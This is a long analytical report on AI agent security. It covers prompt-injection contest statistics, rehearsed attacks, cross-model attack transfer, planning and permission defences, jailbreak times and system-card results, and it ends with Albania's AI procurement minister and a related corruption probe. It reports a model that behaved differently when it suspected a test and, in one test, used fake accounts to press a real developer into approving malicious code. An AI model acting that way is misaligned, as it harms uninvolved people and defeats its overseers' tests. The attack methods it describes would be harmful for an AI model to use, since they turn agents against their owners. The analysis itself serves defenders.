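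Newer models still resist a single attempt better than repeated ones. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 21 scenarios. An attacking model succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on its first turn, and in 8.3% to 19.0% when it had 15 rounds to adapt. Repetition alone could explain much of that increase, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

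An operator can counter repeated attempts by limiting how often a stranger may try, but that does much less against someone who has already worked out what to send.

### Two public contests

The largest tests of AI agents have been contests run by Gray Swan, a security company that AI developers pay to find weaknesses in their models. In its contest in March and April 2025, members of the public tried to make agents break their own rules. In one scenario, a clerk's assistant had to keep each patient's records from other patients. In another, entrants tried to make a pharmaceutical sales agent sell insulin for $350 or more, despite a legal price limit of $35. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

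*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's second contest, held in late 2025. Entrants could use only indirect prompt injection, so they controlled one email, file or web page that the agent would read. They usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user.

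| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |

In a contest in spring 2025, entrants got every model to commit every kind of violation the contest covered. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for talking to the agent directly. An agent that reads bids or invoices is exposed to indirect injection because outsiders write those documents.

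The similar success rates per attempt do not show that models failed to improve between the contests, because the late-2025 contest used different models and scenarios, and hiding the harm made success harder. Rates also differed widely between models, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the conditions for its final message. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attempts with a harmful action met those conditions, so it took the harmful action about four times as often as its 0.5% rate suggests. A user who notices the action may be able to undo it, but not if the agent has sent a password to a stranger.

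### Why every model failed

Entrants made so many attempts that they broke every model, even those with a low success rate per attempt. They made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, which at a 0.5% success rate is about 60 successes.

Opus was much easier to beat in some scenarios than in others, as with the targets in repeated jailbreak tests. The published results cover 37 of the scenarios, with an average of about 320 attempts on each. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, entrants should have beaten Opus in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in 13. Entrants also tried some scenarios more often than others, which may explain part of the gap.

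The other 24 scenarios can't be called safe, because a true success rate of 0.9% per attempt would still produce 320 failures in a row about one time in 20. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts until the contest ended, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

The success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking, so it doesn't reliably show how well a defence works. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, entrants attacking one model succeeded in 9.3% of attempts without a defence and 23.8% with a detector. This is probably because different people tried different things, and some reused an attack that had already worked, rather than because the detector made the model so much weaker.

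### Attacks that carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all 13 models and two others. How often an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

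CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A likely explanation is that an attack on a strong model has to exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, while an attack on a weak one can rely on a flaw that other developers have fixed. But the sample is only 44 attacks, and they may look more transferable than they are because entrants who beat one model could adapt the same attack for others during the contest.

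Some attacks hardly needed adapting. One entrant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who has fooled one company's AI agent may be able to fool thousands of others that run on the same model, and quite a few that run on another, whereas a con artist who has fooled one procurement officer must deal with different worries and a different boss when approaching the next.

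This weakens the safeguard of having a second model check the first. Anthropic's shopkeeper and its AI manager shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. A manager running on another company's model would have different blind spots, but the transfer rates suggest that if it read the same text, it would still miss roughly half to four-fifths of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5.

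Models still differ. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4, although the two models did about equally well overall. The ranking changed from scenario to scenario, so a company can't rely on a general ranking to choose an agent for a particular job.

### Rehearsal

An attacker can practise on an AI system in private. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this on an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. Their attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. They gave it a description of the machine, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the machine order something worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red tested many messages in the simulation,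 then achieved all three goals on the real machine.

The Wall Street Journal reporter who brought down Anthropic's shop sent it more than 140 messages, and anyone watching could have stepped in. Attackers who rehearse elsewhere make their mistakes where the owner can't see them, so the owner's log may contain only the message that worked.

Rehearsal can also make an attack worthwhile for an outsider at much lower stakes. In the earlier example, a hidden passage in a bid cost $20, worked once in 200 tries and carried a 5% risk of a $100,000 loss, so it was worthwhile only for stakes of about $1 million. If the bidder first spends $4,000 practising on a copy of the system and finds a passage that works half the time, the total expected cost is $9,020 and the attack is worthwhile for stakes above about $18,000. The city's penalty is unchanged, but it deters far fewer people because the bidder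 has to risk it only once.

A briber can practise on someone similar to a human official but not on an exact copy, so the first real offer is risky, and the official will remember it. In the tests that Jain and colleagues ran, by contrast, the attacker kept information from every round, while the defending model processed each message with no memory of earlier ones.

Hired attackers are affordable too. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a defence whose developers paid seven experts about $20,000. The experts worked for 144 hours in total and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. Each successful attack cost about $52, far less than the $88,000 invoices that criminals have been sending to financial controllers.

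### Testing and repair

The features that help attackers also help defenders. Stings and phishing drills can test each person only a few times, but an AI developer can test a model millions of times, changing one detail at a time, without making it more suspicious.

When a developer replaces a model with a fixed version, every customer who uses the new version also gets the fix at once. Phishing training, by contrast, has to reach employees one at a time, and it helped only a little at the Californian hospital system. A model fix doesn't reach people who keep running an earlier version they downloaded, and attackers can reuse whatever they have found until the old version is replaced.

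OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a range of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when an attack worked and the defenders when they resisted and finished their task. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. When OpenAI repeated the human attacks from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, none worked on GPT-5.6, but this was a fixed test using old attacks. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could practise on GPT-5.6, just under 4% worked.

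The gap between none and 4% is far smaller than the gaps that Nasr and colleagues found a year earlier, even with an attacker that did better than people in those scenarios. This is real progress, but on harder sets of attacks and tasks that the developers had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, so what it had learned carried over only partly to new attacks. OpenAI was also testing its own model with its own attacker, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

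Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that an attacker trained against a single model tended to settle on one narrow type of attack, so they trained GPT-Red against many models. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training helps only if the attacks keep changing in response to the defence, and the results for GPT-5.6 fit that view.

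### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Other developers assume that some attacks will always fool the model, and try to limit the damage. One approach separates instructions from data. CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, uses two models. A planning model writes a program of steps, and a quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't change the steps (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

Suppose the city asks such an agent to pay this month's invoice from its asphalt supplier. The planning model receives only this request and plans to find the invoice, read the amount and pay the account on file. The quarantined model then reads the invoice and returns a number. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the city's bank details to a stranger, the agent won't send the email, because the plan contains no such step. But if the invoice states a false amount, the agent may still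 pay it.

The other approach is least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that gives each program only the permissions its task requires. Progent takes this approach, checking every action against a set of rules before the action takes effect. An agent summarising a calendar would have no permission to send money, even if a calendar entry contained an instruction to do so.

Both systems did very well on fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study because most of their chosen attacks could not work against an agent that plans before reading anything untrusted. They added that such systems suit only some tasks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) gave Progent an adaptive test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* because, they note, the earlier defences had also looked strong until attackers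 adapted.

Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at the one part of Progent that an attacker might fool, a language model that writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works. They used three groups of eight AgentDojo user tasks and ran the whole experiment three times. The table gives the share of combinations of user task and attacker's goal on which the attack worked. The last row gives the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

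| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. This evidence is encouraging but weak. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that did poorly even at ordinary tasks, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their attempt to fool the rule-writing model made the attack less persuasive to the agent.

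More importantly, while the program that Nasr and colleagues used could revise each attack up to 800 times, these researchers designed only one attack, by hand, so their test was hardly adaptive. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, though they are frank about these limits.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for its own simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent, built for agents that run commands on a computer. Neither version clearly reduced the success of attacks in tests on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each model. The paper cautions that this result may not hold for other versions. One possible reason is that an agent with general permission to run commands already has most of what an attacker needs, and rules that took this permission away would stop it from doing its job.

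The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an injected instruction reaches an email agent in a request from another agent. The email agent's planning model treats the request as trusted and follows the instruction. Anthropic's AI manager had similarly accepted forged documents because they came through its subordinate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proposes a version of CaMeL that tracks untrusted material as it moves between agents. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against this version in one set of tests, and that in another set it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with separate safeguards.

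Limiting an agent's permissions usually makes it somewhat less useful. In a test by CaMeL's developers, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and using CaMeL required almost three times as much text processing. Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. *Twin Agent* (2026) is designed to reduce the loss of usefulness. One agent explores untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which acts. Longer hints make the second agent more useful but give an attacker more opportunity to influence it, and the developers acknowledge they can't guarantee that stronger attacks will fail.

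Permissions can keep outsiders from using an agent to do things it was never authorised to do, but they do much less to protect the work it was authorised to do. The city can stop its bid-scoring agent from emailing bank details, for example, but not from giving a bid a high score, because scoring bids is its job. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for these defences is tasks in which untrusted text has to influence an important action.

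### Do contests exaggerate the danger?

Contest entrants are invited, compete for prizes and face no punishment, whereas a real attacker may go to prison and has to find the target unaided. Dziemian and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their entrants could see the whole conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and learned at once how the agent had responded. They describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

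Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. Injections succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. The contest also left out the logs, bans and human approvals that a careful company would add.

The prize money was small, however, and averaged about $86 per entrant in both contests. Someone hoping to divert an $88,000 payment has a much stronger reason to persist and can spend months trying. The organisers also hid the models' names from entrants, whereas a criminal can often find out which model they are attacking. In the late-2025 contest, entrants had to succeed with one planted text and could not follow up on the agent's response.

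The lack of punishment is unrealistic for named firms, but realistic for attackers who are anonymous or beyond the law's reach. People also attack agents outside contests. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026.

The objection is therefore a strong reason not to use contest results to predict how many attacks will succeed in ordinary use. But it does little to weaken the finding that every model tested could be beaten, because an attack that works in a contest will also work for a criminal, and many unskilled criminals can later copy what one skilled, law-abiding entrant discovers.

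Contests may soon start to err in the other direction. Gray Swan repeated its indirect-injection contest five times between the start of 2026 and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October it launched the largest so far, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially harder to break since the first contest in 2024, when clever entrants could usually beat even the best models within about a day.

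Breaking an agent now takes much more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The top entrant in the early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for it. If such people drop out, fewer attacks will succeed even if the models stay the same. The organisers would then need to raise the prizes, or use automated attackers like GPT-Red, to find out whether the models had become stronger or the entrants weaker.

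## Whether AI safeguards are strongest where the stakes are highest

If a decision becomes ten times as valuable to outsiders, whoever is responsible for it can offset the extra pressure by making it ten times as hard to influence. AI developers have made some attacks more than ten times as hard, but mainly those aimed at getting help with a few very dangerous activities.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how many working hours it takes to break AI systems' safeguards. The institute is a government body that attacks leading AI systems, often in partnership with their developers, to find weaknesses. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to the same model, and record how long each one takes to find.

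### Ten minutes or seven hours

The table combines the Institute's published times with rougher ones from a talk by one of its researchers, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older system) | over 7 hours (newer system) |
| Recent systems from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
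| One model, different topics | about 10 minutes (other harmful topics) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

Of the two systems released six months apart, the older took 10 minutes to break and the newer took about seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. This is a large improvement, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. The attack used on the older system was also already public, so the 10 minutes excludes the time spent inventing it. For the newer system, the experts had to develop their own attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do this.

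If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, breaking the older system cost about $33 and breaking the newer one cost at least $1,400. The higher price may put off someone who is just curious. But if an agent that awards road contracts were as hard to break as the newer system, $1,400 would hardly discourage a bidder who stands to gain $1 million.

The Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Davies said that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress, and expects this to continue wherever attackers are determined. Models that anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because users can switch off any monitoring and cheaply remove the training that makes the models refuse requests.

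### Investment and capability

UK AISI compared how well models resisted attack in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. The Institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into developing, testing and deploying defences.

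The contest alone is weak support for that conclusion. It included 22 models, too few to rule out a considerably stronger link with capability, and the Institute does not report what each company spent. The comparison between topics is more convincing. A model is equally capable whether someone asks it about biology or something else, yet the time needed to break it differed by a factor of about 30. Companies had added monitoring and training aimed specifically at biological misuse.

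Some of that difference may come from the topic. The Institute notes that a harmful activity is easier to guard against when few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. A company can block most detailed questions about making weapons without annoying many customers. But an agent that scores bids can't block all attempts to persuade it, because every bidder has a legitimate reason to try.

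### Harm to the public and gain to an outsider

The jailbreak times concern users who want dangerous help, and companies guard against these users because such help could harm the public. That harm is different from what an outsider stands to gain by manipulating a system. A terrorist may make no money from a jailbreak, while a bidder could make a fortune by deceiving a procurement agent without endangering anyone's life. The Institute's results therefore show that protection increases with one kind of danger, but not that a system judging a contract or an insurance claim gets more protection when the contract or claim is larger.

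Anthropic's recent releases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened its safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. It acknowledges in that version's *System Card* (2026) that the safeguards will therefore block some harmless requests.

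Anthropic has also given a weaker budget model, Claude Haiku 5.5, somewhat less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards than those of its other recent models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests of multi-stage hacking with the safeguards off, Haiku completed 3.3% of challenges and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. Matching safeguards to hacking ability is sensible if the danger is that the model will help a hacker. It would be a poor guide to protecting a company's money, because a cheap model that approves refunds can lose as much as an expensive one.

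Developers may also invest in safeguards after an attack has hurt them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a jailbreak technique that led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic then added a classifier, a program that sorts harmful from harmless exchanges, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so, like any fixed test, it doesn't show how well the safeguard handles new attacks. A business that loses $5,000 because someone deceived its refund agent is unlikely to prompt a comparable response.

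### Prompt injection in 2026

An agent that reads bids or invoices relies mainly on its resistance to prompt injection for protection against manipulation. Developers report this resistance in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. The table gives results for models tested both with and without added safeguards, taken from Anthropic and from two VentureBeat articles on its system cards.

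| Model | Task | What the rate measures | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Using a browser | Attempts | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Using a browser | Attempts | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Using a browser | Attempts | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Using a browser | Attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
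| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Using a browser | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The tests on Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used an adaptive attacker with 100 tries in each simulated environment. The improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate to between a fifth and a seventh of its previous level. Without safeguards, the most resistant model did less than twice as well as the least resistant. This agrees with the Institute's view that work on defences matters more than capability. The quality of the safeguards also matters, since an earlier set reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

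The rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards is about four times that for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic probably used stronger attacks by then, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model was easier to fool. Within the May results, the rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. The more capable models did better, but they were also newer and may have had more training against injection.

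Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5, though far less capable than Opus 5.5, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. This suggests that its resistance comes from training rather than capability. However, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test, so capability may still help.

An AI system's vulnerability to attack can depend as much on the task as on the model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to the 78.6% in the table by the 200th attempt. The percentages after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test may have been small. But eight months later, most of Haiku 5.5's remaining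 weakness on the Gray Swan test was also in operating a computer through its screen. An agent that pays suppliers by clicking through a bank's website would be doing this kind of work.

Browser agents now resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 2%, but attackers must still work much harder against a defence at this level than against those of a year earlier.

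Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 did worse in some other respects:

- As an agent writing code or operating a computer without added safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.
- In long conversations, it became safer on biological weapons and less safe on surveillance and influence operations.

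Haiku 5.5 changed in almost the opposite way, improving on surveillance and influence operations but getting worse on weapons when developers used it without a system prompt, the standing instructions that normally tell a model how to behave. It also refused more malicious computer-use requests than the much more capable Opus 5.5. A new model can therefore be safer overall but less safe for the particular job a company has in mind.

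OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an April 2026 model it has since replaced, was much less informative. VentureBeat found that its only section on prompt injection covered known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI ran a fixed test for that card, although it later used an adaptive attacker on GPT-5.6. Someone choosing between the two companies' models that spring could not have used the published cards to compare their resistance to prompt injection.

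### Models that suspect a test

Even a thorough test may give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested might be harmless if it doesn't affect what the model does, so Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it did. It found a link between awareness of a test and a specific choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the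 company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, since readers can't correct a test result without knowing which way it is wrong.

An incident in July 2026 shows that the error can occur in either direction. During one of the Institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack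 would harm real people.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test. If recognition was the cause, the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

These findings come from tests of a model's own conduct and may not apply equally to prompt injection. A payment agent that suspects a test might examine an invoice with unusual care, much as a politician might refuse a bribe that looks like a trap. It could also mistake a real account for a simulated one and approve a payment it would otherwise question. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may suspect a test.

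Companies can rely less on tests by monitoring agents as they work, often with a second AI system that reads their actions and reasoning. Such monitoring is becoming harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

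### Protections that come with office

Human officials usually face more scrutiny as they gain authority. In the US federal government, senior officials must publicly disclose their finances, while many junior employees who handle contracts file confidential reports. The Internal Revenue Service's own rules call for an annual audit of the president's tax returns. Some governments also use pay as a safeguard. Singapore ties its ministers' salaries to the incomes of its highest earners, partly to give them less reason to take bribes.

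These protections don't grow in proportion to the stakes either. The US president has vastly more authority than an ordinary member of Congress but earns a little over twice as much, $400,000 a year compared with $174,000. If the risk of losing a salary is just enough to deter a $50,000 bribe, deterring a $500,000 bribe would take ten times the pay or ten times the chance of detection. Raising the chance of detection through audits and disclosure is often cheaper than raising pay.

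Audits can protect an AI agent from outside pressure, but high pay can't, because the agent has no salary to lose. A company could check one in a hundred of its agent's small payments and every payment above $10,000. It could also publish how often outsiders have changed the agent's decisions.

Rules on disclosure and audits usually come with an official's post, whoever holds it, while most of an AI agent's resistance to pressure comes from the developer of its model, which may not know how much authority a customer has given the agent. One company may use Haiku 5.5 to sort customer complaints while another uses the same model to approve refunds. Anthropic advises developers who build on Haiku to add their own safeguards. An official promoted to a senior post has to follow its stricter disclosure rules, but a company that raises its agent's spending limit from $500 to $50,000 can leave its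 other safeguards unchanged.

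## Albania's AI minister and pressure on the people behind an AI system

Although an AI agent has no salary to lose, it also has no use for a bribe. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, based a policy on this in September 2025, when he presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, which covers everything the state buys, from roads to software. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would make all decisions on tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts. Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

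At the time of the promise, a former president and the mayor of Tirana, the capital, were in jail on corruption charges, and a former deputy prime minister had fled the country. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU requires it to reduce corruption first.

### An official with no cousins

*Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption* reports that Rama has called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair. An official in such a country may favour a bidder without taking any money, perhaps because the bidder employs a relative. Diella has no relatives and, according to a video of the avatar quoted in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, "no ambitions or personal interests".

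A bribe can't raise a bidder's chance of winning if the decision-maker wants nothing, so it wastes money however valuable the contract is. High pay and heavy penalties for human officials deter bribery less, because they only increase the bribe an official would require.

Rama also claimed that Diella would be immune to intimidation. This may be the stronger part of his argument, because software has no family to threaten and no private life to film. Montesinos kept some Peruvians loyal by filming them in compromising situations.

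Finally, Jakes says Diella's work can be audited. Besides reading logs, auditors could give the system the same bids with the companies' names switched and see whether the ranking changed. They can't do this with an official who remembers the first round. Passing many such tests would be better evidence of the system's impartiality than most officials could offer of their own.

This argument is strong for bribes, threats and family favours, but it does not cover deception, since a bidder could still hide instructions to the system in a bid. It also assumes that the people who set up the system are honest. Andi Hoxhaj, who studies law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, stated this condition when he said that AI could judge bids objectively "if programmed correctly", as quoted by Jagonews24.

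### Diella's work up to late 2026

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). It helps citizens apply for documents and services, which they once had to bribe clerks to obtain. This may have reduced petty corruption, though Jakes says nobody can measure by how much.

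Diella's role in procurement was much smaller than its title suggested. A week after its appointment, the avatar told parliament that it was "not here to replace people" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). In January 2026, Jakes said Diella would soon summarise bids and assess which bidder was best qualified. A month later, the IT expert Besmir Semanaj said there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The court case in that title concerns an actor who says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent.

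The plans were still changing in November 2026. On 10 November, 24 Orë's *"IA do të jetë ndryshim loje", Rama nga Parisi* reported that Rama was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI. A week later he presented a new system in which a central body buys for ministries. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reported that AI would analyse risks, and 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella would oversee the process. But the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that people will continue to make the decisions. According to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of bringing AI into procurement by autumn, apparently that of 2027.

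Rama's claim therefore remains untested. Jakes cites a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, that credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see how Diella could have done so before it could compare bids.

### The investigation of AKSHI

Nicole Anliker of the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* reports that AKSHI also manages state databases and many of the government's other computer systems, and answers directly to Rama. In December 2025, three months after Diella's appointment, a court put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspects both of belonging to a criminal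 group that rigged the agency's tenders. SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading the group.

The case covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices and steered millions of euros to companies connected to the two businessmen. They also allege that officials received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders. These last details come from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, summarised in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

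Both businessmen evaded arrest at first. French authorities caught Beqiraj in July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police arrested Agasi, the last fugitive in the case, on 26 August. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court overturned part of that decision.

The High Court has since replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a requirement to report to the authorities twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The investigation now also covers Agasi's links with Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported in October that Hyseni had also been under house arrest.

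These are only allegations. IntelliNews reported in August that prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and Karçanaj was still under investigation in November. There is also no evidence that anyone altered Diella, and its development was not among the suspect tenders. But this is little evidence of how well Diella would resist interference, because nobody had much reason to tamper with a system that wasn't choosing the winners of tenders.

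### Rigging a tender around an honest judge

The allegations still help in judging Rama's claim, because they describe how people might rig a tender without corrupting whoever compares the bids. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, an article on a blog highly critical of the government, quotes the prosecutors' file. According to the file, the group controlled tenders from the drafting of the terms to the announcement of the winner. The table considers what would have changed if an AI system that nobody could bribe had compared the bids.

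| Stage | Alleged method | Likely effect of an honest AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the budget | Inflating the maximum price | Little, unless it could check market prices |
| Deciding who may bid | Writing criteria that excluded rivals, or classifying contracts so that bidders needed security clearance | Little, because it would apply the criteria it was given |
| Comparing bids | Finding reasons to disqualify rivals | Substantial, if nobody could overrule it |
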